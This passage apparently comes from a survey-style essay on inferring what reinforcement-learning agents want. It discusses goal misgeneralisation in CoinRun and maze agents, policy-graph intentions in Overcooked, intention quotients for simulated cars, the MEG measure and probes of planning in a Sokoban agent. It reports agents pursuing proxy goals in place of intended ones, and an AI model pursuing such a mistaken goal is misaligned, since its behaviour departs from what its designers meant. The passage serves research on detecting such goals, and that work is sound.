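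The actor and the critic share the network that processes the image, so their differences probably arose after that stage. Their common indifference to the coin could have arisen in the shared network, as one would expect if the agent failed to recognise coins in unusual places. The test with the permeable wall doesn't rule this out. In training, the level ended when the agent touched the coin, so it never learned what to do if it reached the wall and found no coin. An agent that expected a coin there might also have kept running.

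Two further tests would separate the three explanations. In the first, researchers would use activation patching to record the internal pattern that a coin by the wall produces and copy it to the part of the representation that stands for a spot in the middle of the level. The second would use a level in which the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end.

| Explanation | Coin pattern copied to mid-level | Route that first leads left |
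|---|---|---|
| Wants the right-hand end | Runs on | Takes the detour |
| Wants the coin but fails to recognise it | Goes to that spot | Takes the detour |
| Only reacts | Runs on | Gets stuck |

Positive results would be more informative than negative ones, which could have other explanations. If the agent ran on, it might not have recognized the copied pattern as a coin. If it got stuck, it might have had a goal but no experience of detours.

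Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment comes close to the detour test. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese. The agent navigated new mazes to the top right corner and ignored the cheese. Always moving up and right doesn't solve a maze, so a short list of reactions is a less plausible explanation here than in CoinRun.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way). One could describe the agent as wanting yellow things, or as wanting the line and recognising it by its colour. It is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish these descriptions. Nothing in training required the agent to represent the line as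 distinct from its colour, so there may be no fact about which description is right.

An agent can also have a wrong goal and a wrong perception at once. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it needed only half. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys already in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

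### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether an agent has the wrong goal or none. It compares two explanations of an observed path:

- P(path | agent) = Σ over goals of P(path | goal) × prior probability of the goal
- P(path | device) = Σ over devices of P(path | device) × prior probability of the device

A device is a fixed rule that chooses a move based on what is directly ahead. A policy counts as goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in new conditions and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

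The test was checked on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led directly to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. The probability was only 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

This success depends on which goals the researchers listed. Every goal was a square of the grid, and agents pursued their goals by good routes apart from random slips. The list had no entry for an agent that wants the real goal but believes it hasn't moved, so such an agent would count as wanting the old position. Langosco and colleagues add that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

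### Intentions in a policy graph

An observer can compile statistics on what an agent does without access to its network. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, turn these statistics into a graph. Each node is a simplified description of the situation, such as "holding an onion, pot empty". The links show how likely the agent is to take each action in that situation and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. The researchers estimate both probabilities by counting.

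The observer then proposes desires. A desire d consists of a set of situations and an action to perform in one of them, such as delivering soup when holding soup at the serving hatch. The agent's intention to fulfil it from state s is defined as

I_d(s) = probability that the agent, starting from s, will go on to fulfil d

The observer also sets a threshold, and the method attributes an intention only where I_d(s) reaches it. With a lower threshold, the method explains more of the behaviour, but more of the intentions it attributes will go unfulfilled.

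Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make onion soup together. In one situation, a cook stood in front of a pot of finished soup with a dish in its hand, but its intention to serve was only 0.505. The graph helped to explain the low figure. The other cook was near the dishes and often picked one up. If that cook couldn't then get any soup, it was stuck with the dish and stopped cooking, so the first cook often let it serve instead.

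The method can find only intentions to fulfil desires on the observer's list. In one kitchen, a counter separated the two cooks, and they could make soup only by passing ingredients across it. The listed desires were putting onions in the pot and serving soup, and the cook on the left could do neither from its side. The method therefore attributed no intentions to that cook, although the pair scored well and needed its help to do so. Adding "pass an onion" to the list would presumably have changed the result.

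Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, identifies a flaw in the definition of I_d(s), which is high if the agent works towards an outcome but also if the outcome is easy to reach from s. Montese is developing a second quantity, the potential intention, defined as the highest value I_d could take if the agent chose every action with that outcome in mind. An agent whose actual value is far below its potential one is probably not trying very hard. This correction would still not distinguish side effects from intended outcomes. If taking the lift always makes a resident wait, a delivery robot that takes the lift causes the wait as reliably as the delivery, and the graph would attribute both intentions to the robot if both were on the list.

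Montese's team has also applied the method to recorded driving, where it explains, for example, that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. The intention value is a prediction based on how often cars in similar recorded situations went on to avoid a collision, and it would be just as accurate for a car that had stopped because of a shadow.

### Comparing an agent with the best and the worst

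Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, take into account what the agent could have done instead. They start from an event that has already happened, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and compute three probabilities of the event from each state that led up to it: under the agent's policy, under the policy most likely to cause it, and under the policy least likely to. Two measures follow:

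- scope of agency = P(most likely) − P(least likely)
- intention quotient = [P(agent) − P(least likely)] / scope of agency

If the best possible driver would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.1, the worst with probability 0.9 and the actual car with probability 0.7, the scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. The quotient for a whole sequence of states is an average that gives more weight to states where the agent had more influence. A high quotient counts as evidence of intention only if the scope is also high, because a car on sheet ice may hit someone whatever it does.

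They illustrate this with a simulated car on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks its view of a crossing. The quotient for the collision was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, too low for any conclusion. They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautiously the pedestrian behaved and whether the truck was there, keeping only variations that still ended in a collision. Over 21 sequences, the quotient rose to 0.84, above their threshold of 0.75, and the scope rose to 0.50, just meeting their threshold of 0.5. They concluded that there was evidence the car intended to hit the pedestrian. A second driving policy had a quotient of 0.14, which was evidence against intention, and a third still had a quotient of about 0.53 after 100 sequences.

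The method needs the agent's policy, an accurate model of the road, the car and the pedestrian, and a fair set of alternatives for comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is near, because almost any driver looks reckless compared with a car that never moves.

They say they can claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because the agent's beliefs are unknown. This is a serious limitation for an agent with learned perception. When someone steps into the road, driving on may be almost as likely to hit them as aiming for them, so a car that never detects pedestrians could get a high quotient. The measure is meant to help separate intended harm from negligence and accident, but telling a car that intends to hit a pedestrian from one that fails to detect them requires evidence about what the car perceived.

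*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring intention by rating a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averaging the ratings. Chiappetta and Mahari intend the score as a guide to how much supervision a system needs, but have not yet validated it. A high average would suggest that a system is persistently pursuing something, but would not show what it is pursuing.

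### How well a goal predicts the actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. If attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, one can measure how much it helps. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses. For a single decision it is

MEG = highest average, over all β, of [log P_β(action) − log(1 / number of actions)]

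P_β is the earlier noisy-competence formula, with the goal's utility as the value. Each β stands for a different level of skill, so an agent need not be perfect to count as goal-directed. Among policies with a given level of success, the formula gives the most random one, so we assume nothing else about the agent.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β gives its moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. An agent also scores 0 for any goal that its actions cannot affect.

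A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident, and they note that one could give a minus sign to agents that do worse than chance. But this would again assume that the agent is competent. A hungry mouse with a faulty sense of direction, which always perceives the cheese on the wrong side, would score −0.69, the same as a healthy mouse that dislikes cheese.

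When nobody knows the goal, researchers can supply a class of possible goals, and the measure uses the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. The important choice is how wide to make the class. If it lets every action in every situation have its own utility, it includes the goal of doing exactly what the agent does, so any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score. A narrower class makes the score more informative but may leave out the real goal. On CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" lead to the same actions, so no measure of this kind could distinguish them without data from levels where the actions differ.

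### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what one can infer from a policy, and they point out that looking at how the agent computes its actions may reveal more. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and her opponent Bob is betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, which leads to a showdown, and she calls.

When Alice calls Bob's bet in a card game, she may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her goals are opposite in the two cases, and so are her beliefs about who is ahead, so she takes the same action. The first Alice's program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is good, while the second's estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is poor. Anyone who could read the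 program would know which Alice it was, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that.

The variables in a trained network aren't labelled, so researchers have to find them. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had learned from rewards alone, and nobody had built a planning procedure into it.

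For each square of the board, the researchers used linear probes to read from the network's activations the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed a route that the player and the boxes had yet to follow. The researchers then changed the activations to represent a different route, and the agent often followed it, even when it was longer than the original.

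The probes show that the network encodes a future route, and the interventions show that this route influences the agent's moves. Together, these results are good evidence that the agent does not only react. Behaviour alone could not have established this, because a large enough table of reactions would produce the same moves as an agent that plans. The results also mean that, for this agent, "it went left in order to push the box up later" can be a testable claim about the network.

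The plan is better evidence of what the agent intends to do than of why. A route that brings a box to a marked square could come from an agent that wants to solve the puzzle or from one that wants boxes on squares of a certain colour. If researchers found a plan in the CoinRun agent that ended at the wall, they could reject the explanation that the agent only reacts, but they would still have to find out whether the network represented a coin at the wall.

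The method may not carry over to larger agents. The Sokoban network is small and processes the board as a grid, so each square has its own activations. The whole board is visible, and a few directions per square are enough to describe any plan. A robot in a kitchen sees only part of the room, and its policy may have learned from demonstrations that it can reproduce without planning. The experiments in which robot arms followed copied activations to a recorded position show that an internal state can determine a path without being a plan for reaching a goal. Researchers would also have to guess what a kitchen plan consists of before training a probe to find it. If they guessed wrong, the probe might still be accurate, because many things in a kitchen correlate with what the robot is about to do.
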